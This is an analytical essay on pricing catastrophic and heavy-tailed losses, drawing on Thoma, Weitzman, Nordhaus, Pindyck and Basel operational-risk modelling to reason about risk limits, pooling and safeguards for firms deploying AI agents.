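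Putting a price on ruin seems to be the best basis for the decision, because the answer then depends on both the size of the loss and its probability. But it is a poor rule for individual actions when nobody knows the probability within a factor of ten. A deployer could use a range of prices and probabilities to set a limit for the whole firm, then turn that limit into permissions that software can enforce. The limit would still be a judgment, but people could see what it costs and argue about it.

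### One user's risk or the designer's

The rules so far assume that it is clear whose losses count. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Johanna Thoma (2022) asks whether an AI agent should handle risk the way its individual user would, or the way a designer who controls thousands of similar decisions would.

In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre must send its only team to one of two accidents. The team is certain to save one person at the first, and has a 50% chance of saving three people at the second but will otherwise save nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. She has no survey to support the prediction, though it seems plausible. The case for the certain rescue is stronger if the chance of saving three is only 34%,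 because the riskier option then saves an average of 1.02 people, barely more than the one who could be saved for certain.

Now suppose a designer must set one policy for 100 such decisions. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and saves fewer than 100 only if it succeeds 33 times or fewer. The chance of that is about 1 in 2,300, as with Samuelson's coin. Thoma concludes that a designer should be risk neutral in such decisions, meaning that the designer should compare policies only by their average outcomes.

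She reaches the same result for a self-driving car. Staying in its lane has a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, while changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A cautious driver might stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such situations, always staying in the lane kills 300 people on average. Always changing lanes kills 200 on average, with about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

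Thoma doesn't claim that the designer's view should always take priority. If users carry the responsibility, it seems unfair to impose choices on them that make sense only across many cases. Reasonable people also disagree about risk, which is an argument for letting users choose their own settings. When a designer doesn't know what a user would want, Thoma suggests following the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, though the total result will almost certainly be worse. Risk-neutral design avoids that loss, but it gives companies or governments control over choices individuals used to make. It also makes shared responsibility harder to defend, because a policy justified for the designer may not be justified for the user.

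According to Thoma, standard AI design has in effect adopted the designer's view, because developers build agents to maximise the expected value of an objective. Maximising expected value can fail when losses compound. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) uses the coin that adds 50% or removes 40% to show that training an agent to maximise expected reward can produce a policy with negative long-term growth.

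Thoma's result also depends on her stated assumption that the rescues are independent. If one fault in a shared model decided all 100 rescues, the gamble would save either 300 people or nobody, each with 50% probability. The average would still be 150, but repetition would no longer make the gamble safe, and a designer could reasonably prefer to save 100 people for certain.

The result also depends on who bears the risk of ruin. Suppose an AI company sets the default permissions for 100,000 customers, each a separate firm worth $10 million, and each customer's agent performs the $150 action once. On average, one customer collapses and the rest gain almost $15 million in total, so the company would calculate that the action is worth allowing. If a single customer performed the action 100,000 times, it would have a 63% chance of collapse. The AI company could spread the loss by collecting $100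 from each customer for a fund that pays $10 million to any customer that collapses. Even if failures were independent, there would be a 26% chance that two or more customers would collapse and the fund would run short.

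## Weitzman's argument about climate catastrophe

The firm in the previous section could at least estimate its chance of ruin. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) asked what happens to expected value when nobody can estimate how likely the worst outcomes are. His answer, the dismal theorem, is that under certain assumptions an extra unit of future consumption has infinite expected value. He wrote about global warming, but the argument applies wherever people must infer the probability of extreme outcomes from limited data and can't put a firm limit on the loss.

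Weitzman's argument assumes, drawing on 22 studies, that doubling greenhouse gases has about a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming and about a 1% chance of causing more than 20°C. He called these numbers "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and argued that their crudeness was a large part of the problem.

### From a bell curve to an infinite value

Let C be people's future consumption, after subtracting climate damage, as a multiple of today's, and let Y be the logarithm of C, which measures growth. Weitzman's main example starts with a normal distribution for Y, with mean μ and standard deviation s.

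Weitzman then needs a value for extra consumption in each possible future. Under constant relative risk aversion, a standard assumption in economics, an extra unit is worth C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it. This value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

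If people know s, the average over all futures is finite:

E[C^(−η)] = exp(−ημ + η²s²/2)

This leaves out the discount for time, which doesn't change the result. If μ = 1, consumption typically grows 2.7-fold. With η = 2, an extra future unit of consumption is worth 0.22 units today if s is 0.5, 1 if s is 1, 403 if s is 2, and 8.9 million if s is 3.

But nobody knows s. Weitzman's observer starts out believing that any large value of s is unlikely but possible, then updates on n past observations. After that, the chance of a large s falls as a power of s, while the value of extra consumption grows as the exponential of s². Even a one-in-a-million chance that s is 3 would add about 9 to the average value, 40 times the figure for s = 0.5.

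Averaging over all values of s turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle. But in the tail, the probability density of a shortfall z in growth falls only like 1/z^(n+k), where k reflects the observer's initial beliefs, while the value of extra consumption rises like e^(ηz). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average value of extra consumption is infinite. Weitzman shows the same result for many other starting distributions if their scale is uncertain.

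### Why more data doesn't remove the problem

More observations make the tail thinner. The table shows the chance that growth falls at least 5 or 10 estimated standard deviations below its mean, if the observer knows the mean and k is 1:

| Evidence | 5 standard deviations | 10 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 observations | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 100 observations | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 20 quadrillion |
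| Exact knowledge of s | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 130 sextillion |

With 100 observations, the smaller shortfall is about four times as likely as under the bell curve, and the larger one is still 6.5 million times as likely. Past data contain few extreme events, so they mostly describe the middle of a distribution.

More data also lowers the level of consumption below which ever deeper losses add more and more to the average. If η is 2 and the estimated standard deviation is 0.5, that level is 0.7% of typical consumption with 10 observations, and about two parts in 10 billion trillion with 100. Everyone would be dead long before consumption fell that far, so the infinity with 100 observations comes from outcomes that make no physical sense.

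### A cap on the loss

Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people die and the value of extra consumption stops rising. He derives D from λ, the rate at which people trade consumption against the risk of death. If λ is 100, for example, people want about 10% more consumption in return for a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. When η is 2:

D = 1/(1 + λ)

A common rough estimate of λ for an individual life is 100, which makes D about 1% of current consumption. Weitzman thinks λ for civilisation as a whole should be much higher, but nobody knows how much higher. If it is 1,000, D is 0.1%.

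The cap makes the expected value finite, but that value grows without limit as λ rises. Enough data will bring the answer close to the truth for any fixed λ. But however much data there is, a critic can change the answer by choosing a large enough λ.

Weitzman's example is a catastrophe with a probability q of 0.5%. The largest share of consumption worth giving up to avoid it is:

qλ / (1 + qλ)

This is 33% if λ is 100 and 83% if λ is 1,000. A programme that removed the whole risk at a cost of half of all consumption would be far too expensive at the first value and well worth the cost at the second, even though the probability of the disaster and the cost of preventing it are the same.

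### Nordhaus on the assumptions

William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and he developed this argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). One condition is that the value of extra consumption becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. People with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000, but no real society behaves that way.

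For the expected value to be infinite, the tail must also be heavy enough. Weitzman makes the very strong assumption that the logarithm of consumption follows a power law. In a simpler model, Nordhaus applies the Pareto law to consumption itself, and an infinite expected value then requires η to be greater than the tail index plus one. Using data from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he estimated a tail index of about 4.2 for large falls in output, so η would have to exceed 5.2. Economists usually put η between 1.5 and 4.

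This evidence is reassuring but not decisive. For falls of more than 70%, Nordhaus's estimate of the tail index drops to about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, and at that value an η of 3.4 would be enough. The record also contains no catastrophe that struck every country at once, which is the kind Weitzman was worried about.

Nordhaus also argued that ice-core records support an upper limit of about 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman's answer to such limits is that nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do. Climate economists usually choose a formula that fits small temperature changes and extend it to large ones. Two of the formulas he discusses can both give consumption losses of 3% at 3°C and about 8% at 5°C, but at 20°C one gives 58% and the other 74%. A deployer that extrapolates from small incidents to its worst possible incident has the same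 difficulty.

Nordhaus also objects that the theorem describes the value of the future but contains no policies to choose between. If nothing can stop the largest asteroids, they may dominate the expected loss without affecting what we should do. Similarly, a deployer gains nothing by paying a reviewer to prevent disasters that the reviewer would also miss.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman accepted that the infinity is easy to remove by changing the utility function or cutting off the tail. The result is then a large finite number that depends on the exact change made. He also pointed out that Nordhaus's own climate model uses the kind of utility function Nordhaus was criticising. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

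### Pindyck on bounded value

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), Robert Pindyck agreed that the value of extra consumption should become very large as consumption nears zero, but saw no reason for it to become infinite. He showed that if this value has a limit, a heavy tail doesn't always justify more protection than a thin one.

He compared two distributions of warming, both with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The thin-tailed one gives a 0.7% chance of exceeding 10°C, and the heavy-tailed one gives 4.1%. In his deliberately severe model, consumption falls to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level at T degrees of warming. With η at 2, the expected value of an extra unit depends on the temperature at which that value stops rising:

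| Value stops rising at | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

With the limit at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for cutting emissions because it makes moderately severe warming more likely, but with the limit at 15°C, the heavy-tailed distribution does. So knowing that a tail is heavy isn't enough to judge how strong the case for precaution is, and the same is true of losses from AI agents.

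An infinite willingness to pay also doesn't help in choosing between programmes, because one that halves the risk and one that removes it would both have infinite value. Weitzman didn't recommend spending everything on the climate. Pindyck adds that society faces other possible catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism. If there were 12 of them and avoiding each seemed worth 10% of national income, the total would be 120%.

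### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Philosophers have found a similar conflict when the probabilities are known. Beckstead and Thomas (2020) show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every theory for ranking uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive.

A chain of options could start with a guaranteed prize. Each later option would have 99% of the previous option's chance of winning, but a vastly better prize. After 1,000 steps, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000, and further steps could make it as small as you like.

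- A reckless theory recommends every swap, so it gives up a certain prize, however good, for a minute chance of an enormous one.
- A timid theory allows someone to refuse a swap at some point, and so to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid slightly worse odds.
- A non-transitive theory can recommend every swap but deny that the last option is better than the first.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, describes a version of the reckless view, often called fanaticism, that applies to losses. It holds that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. Weitzman's model without a cap has this implication. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, objects that fanaticism would in practice have people constantly chasing tiny probabilities of infinite value.

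A cap makes the theory timid instead. A deployer that treats every loss above $10 million as a loss of exactly $10 million would prefer a 99% chance of losing $1 billion to a certain loss of $10 million. This preference may be reasonable for the owners of a company worth only $10 million, who can't lose more than that, but it is much harder to defend if customers would bear the rest of the loss.

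Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. *How to avoid maximizing expected utility* (Monton, 2019) is a prominent defence of this approach. People often do something like this. Francis notes in *Summary*, a short guide to the paradox, that it would be unreasonably timid to stay home and run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops.

The threshold for ignoring a risk would have to be very low, though. Climate scientists use "extremely unlikely" for probabilities of up to 5%, and Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that this range includes most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that anyone who excludes a risk also stops caring how unlikely it is or how bad the outcome would be. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version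 of the rule leads either to verdicts much like the fanatical ones or to circular preferences.

The most obvious difficulty for agents is repetition. With a threshold of 1 in a million per run, a deployer would ignore action B from the opening example, however often the agent repeated it. The threshold should therefore cover everything the agent does over a fixed period, not each call, just as a limit on the chance of ruin does.

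### Precaution against systemic ruin

*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Nassim Taleb and four co-authors, proposes a stricter but narrower rule. If an action might cause ruin that spreads through a whole system, such as the global ecosystem, the rule forbids it until the people who want to act supply near-certain evidence that it is safe. Local harm, even when severe, is left to ordinary risk management. Taleb and his co-authors would therefore restrict genetically modified crops but not small-scale nuclear power.

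How a precautionary principle applies depends largely on which risks count as systemic. Weitzman also described his theorem as a kind of precautionary principle, but he had already reached a different view of modified crops. He argued that natural selection has tried countless genetic combinations, so plants designed for farming are unlikely to outcompete wild ones. He admitted that this didn't rule out a disaster.

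The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a broader objection to strong precautionary rules in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Banning something also creates risks, so a rule against all serious risks can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Limiting the rule to systemic ruin avoids much of this problem, but not when banning something and allowing it might both cause ruin. Weitzman's examples were nuclear power and geoengineering, which are responses to climate change that have dangerous tails of their own.

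The rule would cover few of the actions that deployers sort into tiers. The deletion at PocketOS could have ended the company and badly hurt its customers, but it couldn't have spread through the whole economy. The rule would more plausibly apply to an agent that can change software used by thousands of companies.

### An example with different caps and tails

Despite these objections, Weitzman's argument still supports a more modest conclusion than an infinite value. If the ranking of options depends on an assumed cap or tail, the analyst should state that assumption and show how the ranking changes under different ones. Weitzman recommended trying many formulas for extreme outcomes and trusting the conclusions that hold across them.

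Suppose an agent's action fails once in 10,000 runs and every failure costs at least $1,000. Larger losses follow the Pareto law up to a cap, and anything above the cap counts as the cap. A reviewer who would catch every failure costs $10 per run. Without the reviewer, the average loss per run is:

| Largest possible loss | α = 1 | α = 0.75 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.79 | $1.95 | $6.22 |
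| $10 million | $1.02 | $3.70 | $19.90 |
| $100 million | $1.25 | $6.81 | $63.15 |
| $1 billion | $1.48 | $12.35 | $199.90 |

If α is 1, the reviewer is too expensive under any of these caps, so the deployer doesn't need to settle which cap is right. If α is 0.5, raising the cap from $1 million to $10 million reverses the decision. Readers given only the $6.22 figure would not see the assumption that the decision depends on.

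A simulation can also miss the rare failures that make up much of the average loss. If 10,000 simulated failures followed the Pareto law with α at 0.5 and losses were capped at $1 billion, only about ten would reach the cap, yet these ten would account for half of the average loss. A smaller simulation could easily contain none. Weitzman therefore recommended oversampling the worst scenarios, which works only if the analyst then weights them by their estimated probabilities.

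The deployer can also enforce the cap instead of assuming it. Weitzman thought the only legitimate way out of his problem was strong prior knowledge that limits total damage, and software can sometimes provide it. If the agent can pay only from an account that never holds more than $1 million, no payment error can cost more than that, and the average loss is below $10 per run for all three values of α. The agent could then make payments without the reviewer, although the account limit doesn't cap the cost of leaked customer data.

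## Bank losses from errors and fraud

Weitzman had almost no record of past catastrophes from which to judge the tail, but many banks have recorded their losses from mistakes, fraud and failed systems since the early 2000s. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the international standards for banks, defines operational risk as the risk of such losses from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". Its examples include data entry errors, unauthorised trades, hacking and software failures, so a costly mistake by a bank's AI agent would also count as an operational risk loss.

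Most bank losses from errors and fraud are small, but a few are very large. Barings Bank lost £1.3 billion in 1995, and Société Générale lost €4.9 billion in 2008 (Shevchenko, 2009, *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*).

### How many losses and how large

Under the rules known as Basel II, a bank could use its own model to calculate how much capital to hold against such losses, if its regulator approved. Shevchenko describes a popular method, the loss distribution approach, which models the number of losses (frequency) separately from their size (severity):

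1. Draw the number of losses in a year. Many models use a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate, λ.
2. Draw a size for each loss from a severity distribution, such as the Pareto law.
3. Add up the sizes to get the year's total.
4. Repeat this at least 100,000 times and sort the totals.

The capital requirement was the total yearly loss that would be exceeded in only one year in 1,000, which is the value at risk at the 0.1% level. A bank could calculate this separately for each combination of eight business lines and seven types of event.

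Separating the frequency of losses from their size is useful for deployers because safeguards often affect only one of the two. An approval step reduces the number of bad payments, while a payment limit reduces their size. Frequency is also much easier to estimate than size, since even a short record contains many ordinary losses.

Bank loss data can be misleading because some losses are missing. Banks often log only losses above a threshold, typically around €10,000. Shevchenko shows that fitting a severity distribution to such data without correcting for the missing small losses can seriously underestimate the capital a bank needs. Data from other banks have another gap, because they usually don't include companies that collapsed. A deployer that learns from published AI agent incidents has both problems.

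### One loss makes the bad year

There is a shortcut for losses with a heavy tail. A disastrous total then almost always comes from one enormous loss, so the chance that the year's total exceeds some large amount z is about λ times the chance that a single loss exceeds z. If the bank accepts a probability q of exceeding z in a year, then:

chance that one loss exceeds z ≈ q/λ

In other words, the 1 − q quantile of the yearly total is about the 1 − q/λ quantile of a single loss. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) credits this single-loss approximation to Böcker and Klüppelberg. With the Pareto law it becomes:

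z ≈ m × (λ/q)^(1/α)

Take a deployer whose agents cause ten losses a year on average, each of at least $10,000. If q is 1 in 1,000, then λ/q is 10,000:

| α | Median single loss | Total exceeded in one year out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $14,000 | $1 million |
| 1.25 | $17,000 | $16 million |
| 1 | $20,000 | $100 million |
| 0.8 | $24,000 | $1 billion |

The median loss hardly changes from row to row, but the loss in a bad year becomes 1,000 times larger. Staff who deal with ordinary mistakes every month would have trouble telling which row applied to them.

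At α = 0.8, the probability of a loss above $1 billion in a given year is about 1 in 1,000, compared with about 1 in 660,000 for two losses above $500 million each. Very large annual losses therefore come mostly from a single event.

The approximation leaves out the rest of the year's losses. At α = 2 these average nearly $200,000, so $1.2 million is a better estimate than $1 million. At α = 0.8 they usually come to less than $1 million, which is negligible next to $1 billion. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) finds the approximation very poor when the tail is fairly light and more accurate as the tail gets heavier.

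Under the same formula, halving the number of mistakes reduces the bad-year total by 29% at α = 2 and by 58% at α = 0.8.

The total is hard to estimate because the deployer needs to know the loss that only one in 10,000 losses exceeds, and ten years of records would contain only about 100 losses. Even if those losses perfectly followed a Pareto law with α = 1, the estimate of α would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.2, so the estimated total could be anywhere from $22 million to $1 billion.

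Banks also have to choose which type of distribution to use for loss severity. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) warns that required capital can be unstable from year to year when that choice changes.

### What the loss records show

The best-known study of the tail is by Moscadelli (2004), in *The modelling of operational risk*. He used more than 47,000 losses that 89 banks had reported to the Basel Committee in 2002, and pooled them by business line. He then fitted a curve only to the largest losses in each line, a method called peaks over threshold. Above a high enough threshold, most common distributions have roughly the same shape, so the analyst doesn't need to know the distribution of the small losses. The chance that a loss above the threshold exceeds it by more than y is:

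(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. The tail index α is 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite if ξ is 1 or more.

In asset management, for example, 107 of 1,109 losses were above the threshold of €235,000. The fitted ξ was 0.85, which makes α about 1.18, and only 1% of losses should exceed €2.4 million. This line has a finite mean, but most did not. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, list six of the eight lines with an estimated ξ above 1:

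- corporate finance
- trading and sales
- retail banking
- commercial banking
- payment and settlement
- agency services

The highest estimate was 1.39, for commercial banking, which corresponds to an α of 0.72. Retail brokerage was just under the limit at 0.98.

These estimates are uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb count three lines with ξ significantly above 1 at the 95% confidence level, while Chen and Wang (2024) count two in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*. Pooling 89 banks of different sizes may also have made the tails look heavier than those of any one bank. For six banks, later work quotes ξ values between about 0.50 and 0.86 from *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques* (de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan, 2007). These values would put α between about 1.2 and 2, so mean losses would be finite.

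*Semi-nonparametric Estimation of Operational Risk Capital with Extreme Loss Events* (2021) describes a bank whose largest external fraud was 37 times the size of its second largest. Under a Pareto law with tail exponent α, the chance of a ratio at least this large is 37^(−α), which is about 1 in 1,400 at α = 2 and 1 in 18 at α = 0.8. This is only weak evidence for the heavier tail (α = 0.8), because researchers are more likely to study a bank with such an unusual record.

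The closest evidence for agents may be in other categories that Chen and Wang collect. Published estimates of α are 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, 0.65 for the size of detected frauds in firms, and 1 or less for some cost overruns in IT projects. None of these studies measured losses from AI agents, but a deployer has little reason to assume that its own losses have a much lighter tail.

Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, warned that under such estimates a single loss can use up all the capital a bank holds for operational risk, or even exceed the value of the bank. They called this the "one loss causes ruin" problem. If even one business line has an infinite mean loss, so does the whole bank. They also questioned whether spreading such risks reduces them.

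### When pooling makes things worse

Sharing independent risks normally makes each person's loss more predictable. Whether it also reduces the extreme losses depends on α. By the same argument as for the single-loss approximation, the chance that n independent Pareto losses together exceed a very large amount is about n times the chance for one. The extreme quantile therefore grows in proportion to n^(1/α). If ten departments each have one such loss and split the total equally, the effect is:

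| α | Extreme quantile of ten losses, compared with one | Each department's share, compared with its own loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1.25 | 6.3 times | 0.63 times |
| 1 | 10 times | the same |
| 0.8 | 17.8 times | 1.78 times |

Sharing cuts a department's extreme loss by about two-thirds at α = 2 but raises it by 78% at α = 0.8. Each department pays a tenth of any disaster but is exposed to ten times as many, and when α is below 1, the extra exposure outweighs the smaller share.

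This undermines a rule in Basel II that was meant to be cautious. If a bank couldn't justify its assumptions about how losses in different business lines were related, it had to add up their separate values at risk. As Shevchenko notes, this is equivalent to assuming that the lines always have their bad years together. But if eight independent lines all had an α of 0.8, the bank's extreme quantile would be about 13.5 times that of one line, while the rule would give only eight times. (Agents that share a model can fail together, which the next section covers.)

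For a long time, researchers showed this mainly for the far end of the tail or for special distributions. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) traces the idea to Fama (1965). Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved a much stronger result for independent Pareto losses with α at or below 1. A share in a pool of these losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount above the minimum loss.

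The case of two losses with α = 1 is simple enough to calculate exactly. If x is measured in multiples of the minimum loss, the chance that one loss exceeds x is 1/x. The chance that half of the combined loss exceeds x is:

1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²)

The second term is positive when x is above 1. With a minimum loss of $10,000, a department on its own has a 50% chance of losing more than $20,000 and a 10% chance of losing more than $100,000. If it splits losses equally with another department, these chances rise to 64% and 11.5%.

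No such result is possible when the mean is finite, because a share in the pool then has the same mean as a single loss. If the share were more likely to exceed every amount, its mean would have to be higher. The theorem also covers losses that occur only when a rare event triggers them, which is closer to how agents fail. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) extends the theorem to compare two pools, and finds that the more diversified one is more likely to produce a large loss.

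Samuelson's advice to divide a bet into many small ones therefore doesn't work for these losses. If a deployer replaces one Pareto loss with 100 independent ones, each a hundredth of the size, the extreme quantile of the total is about 3.2 times as large when α = 0.8. Dividing does help with gains, so a company whose research projects have Pareto-distributed profits with infinite means should spread its money across as many as it can.

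### Value at risk or expected shortfall as a limit

A deployer that sets a loss limit for each team wants those limits to add up to a limit for the whole company. Artzner and three colleagues argued in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999) that a good risk measure should be subadditive, meaning that the combined risk is never more than the sum of the separate risks. Value at risk can fail this test even when losses are small and capped.

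For example, two agents might each have an independent 4% chance of losing $1 million. At the 5% level, each has a value at risk of zero, because it loses nothing in 96% of cases. Together they have a 7.84% chance of at least one loss, so their combined value at risk is $1 million. A manager could therefore meet a limit of zero on each team's value at risk by splitting one risky job between two teams.

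Expected shortfall handles this correctly. It is $800,000 for each agent and about $1.03 million for both, less than the $1.6 million that the separate figures add up to. It is also convenient for planning. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2000), Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that the expected shortfall of a loss L is the smallest value, over all choices of t, of:

t + (average of any loss above t)/q

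This average counts cases where L is below t as zero. A company can search for the safest plan and the best t at the same time, without calculating value at risk first.

Expected shortfall is harder to estimate than value at risk because it depends on losses that may not be in the record. With 1,000 recorded losses, a simple estimate of value at risk at the 1% level is roughly the tenth largest loss. If the largest loss were ten times bigger, that estimate would stay the same, but the estimated shortfall could rise a lot. Value at risk is more stable only because it ignores the size of the worst losses. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) shows that N observations from a Pareto law are generally too few to estimate expected shortfall reliably for probabilities below some constant divided by N.

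For a Pareto loss, expected shortfall is α/(α − 1) times value at risk. This multiple is 2 at α = 2, 5 at α = 1.25 and 21 at α = 1.05, and expected shortfall is infinite when α is 1 or below. Using real bank data, *A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data* (2012) estimates ξ, which equals 1/α, at 0.82 for one business line and 1.02 for another. These estimates are close, but they imply a finite expected shortfall for the first line and an infinite one for the second.

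Subadditivity is no longer an advantage in such cases. If pooling makes large losses more likely, a measure that never shows an increase in risk from pooling is either wrong or already infinite. Chen and Wang point out that an infinite measure is of little use.

Moscadelli used the median of the losses above the value at risk instead of their average. The median is always finite, and for a Pareto loss with α = 0.8 it is 2.4 times the value at risk. But half of those losses are larger than the median, and it doesn't show by how much. A deployer that can enforce a maximum loss should probably use expected shortfall. If it can't, value at risk at several levels, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, would at least show how quickly the losses grow.

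### What a cap changes

No bank can lose more than it is worth, so the true mean loss is finite. Cirillo and Taleb agree, but note that the recorded losses can still look exactly like a sample from a distribution with an infinite mean, because that limit is far above any loss in the record.

To use both facts, they transform the capped losses into a version without a cap, fit the usual tail curve to it, and transform the result back. Applied to Moscadelli's estimates with a cap of €100 billion, this method gives an expected shortfall at the 1% level of about €70 million for trading and sales. Moscadelli's median was €8 million.

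The estimates depend moderately on the cap. Halving it reduces the expected shortfall for corporate finance by 13%, from €191 million to €166 million, but barely changes the value at risk. A cap also matters when the mean is already finite, as in asset management, where it reduces the expected shortfall from €16.8 million to €12.8 million.

Chen and Wang accept that money is finite but defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the data better. Even when losses are capped, a sample average can be far below the true mean. In a test by Cirillo and Taleb, 1,000 losses from a capped distribution with α = 0.8 averaged 3,516, although the true mean was 5,940.

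*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) shows that the penalty for pooling remains if each participant's total loss is capped, but may disappear if each separate loss is capped.

If 100 firms are each worth $10 million and each faces one independent loss of at least $10,000 with α = 0.8, a firm on its own has a 0.4% chance of losing everything. Sharing all losses equally raises that chance to about 1%, even with the limit on what each firm can lose, and means that the firms all fail together.

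Now suppose software limits each separate loss to $1 million. The value at risk at the 1% level changes as follows:

| | Firm on its own | Equal share in a pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on each loss | $3.2 million | About $10 million |
| Each loss limited to $1 million | $1 million | About $134,000 |

Pooling triples the extreme loss when there is no limit on what each agent can lose, but reduces it by 87% when there is one. A deployer should therefore set such a limit before relying on many agents to spread the risk.

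### Why regulators withdrew banks' own models

In March 2016, the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed that banks should no longer use their own models to set the minimum capital for operational risk. The Committee gave these reasons:

- The approach was inherently complex.
- Banks modelled their losses in so many different ways that nobody could compare the results.
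- The resulting variation had reduced confidence in banks' reported capital ratios.

This is unsurprising because α is hard to estimate. Two competent teams could fit different curves to the same losses and get very different answers, and a bank has an interest in the lower one.

The final version appeared in December 2017, and the international standard took effect in January 2023. It starts from the bank's business indicator, a measure of its income and some of its expenses averaged over three years. The basic requirement is 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of the rest. A bank with an indicator of €35 billion gets:

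0.12 × 1 + 0.15 × 29 + 0.18 × 5 = €5.37 billion

For banks above €1 billion, the regulator multiplies this by a factor based on past losses. The loss component is 15 times the average annual loss over the previous ten years, and the multiplier is:

ln(e − 1 + (loss component/basic requirement)^0.8)

The multiplier is 1 when the two amounts are equal, which for this bank happens when losses average €358 million a year. One more loss the size of Société Générale's would raise the average by €490 million a year and the multiplier to 1.31, so the bank would need €7.0 billion. Ten years later, the loss would drop out of the average and the requirement would fall again, even if the bank were no safer. A bank with no recorded losses would get the lowest possible multiplier, 0.54, which would reduce its requirement by 46%.

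National regulators may set the multiplier to 1 for every bank and ignore past losses. According to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*, Australia does this, while Canada takes losses into account.

Many specialists opposed the change. Peters, Shevchenko and Hassani (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, recommended standardising the internal models instead. They argued that the proposed formula was unstable, insensitive to risk and superadditive, meaning that a combined bank could need more capital than its parts would separately. The final percentages have the same effect. Two banks with indicators of €1 billion each need €240 million in total before any multiplier, but €270 million if they merge. The increase is a flaw if merging reduces risk, but could be appropriate if α is below 1.

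In *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016), staff at the banks Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse argued that the formula creates no link between what managers do and how much capital the bank needs. A bank that installs better controls needs just as much capital until lower losses appear in its average, which could take decades for rare losses.

A deployer faces the same choice. It could base each team's limit on what the team's agents can reach, such as the amount of money they can move, which is easy to count and hard to manipulate. But unless the deployer adjusts the limit for safeguards, a team that makes its agents' deletions reversible would get no more freedom than one that doesn't. A modelled loss could account for such safeguards, but it would depend on an α that nobody has measured for agents.

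Banks have kept some of their models for this reason. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reports that banks planned to use them under Pillar 2, the part of the Basel rules in which supervisors review each bank's particular risks. There the models help banks examine future risks that a formula based on income and past losses can't capture.

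## A Federal Reserve model of agent fleets, and insurance

A bank can estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the debt the bank would then lose, and the amount outstanding. In August 2026, Nagaraj and Lee adapted this calculation to AI agents. Their monograph gives their own views, not those of the Federal Reserve. They argue that monitoring and rollback can't make some irreversible actions acceptable, and that adding agents to a fleet doesn't dilute the risk from a fault they all share. Both conclusions depend on assumptions that a deployer can check.

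### Expected harm for one agent

For agents, the formula becomes:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Severity here means the average loss per record, account or system that the failure reaches, after any recovery. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps per session, and each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of corrupting customer records. The chance of at least one harmful action is then about 0.2%. A corrupted record costs $100, but staff recover 72% of the damage on average, which leaves $28. If the agent can reach 5,000 records, the expected harm per session is:

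0.002 × $28 × 5,000 = $280

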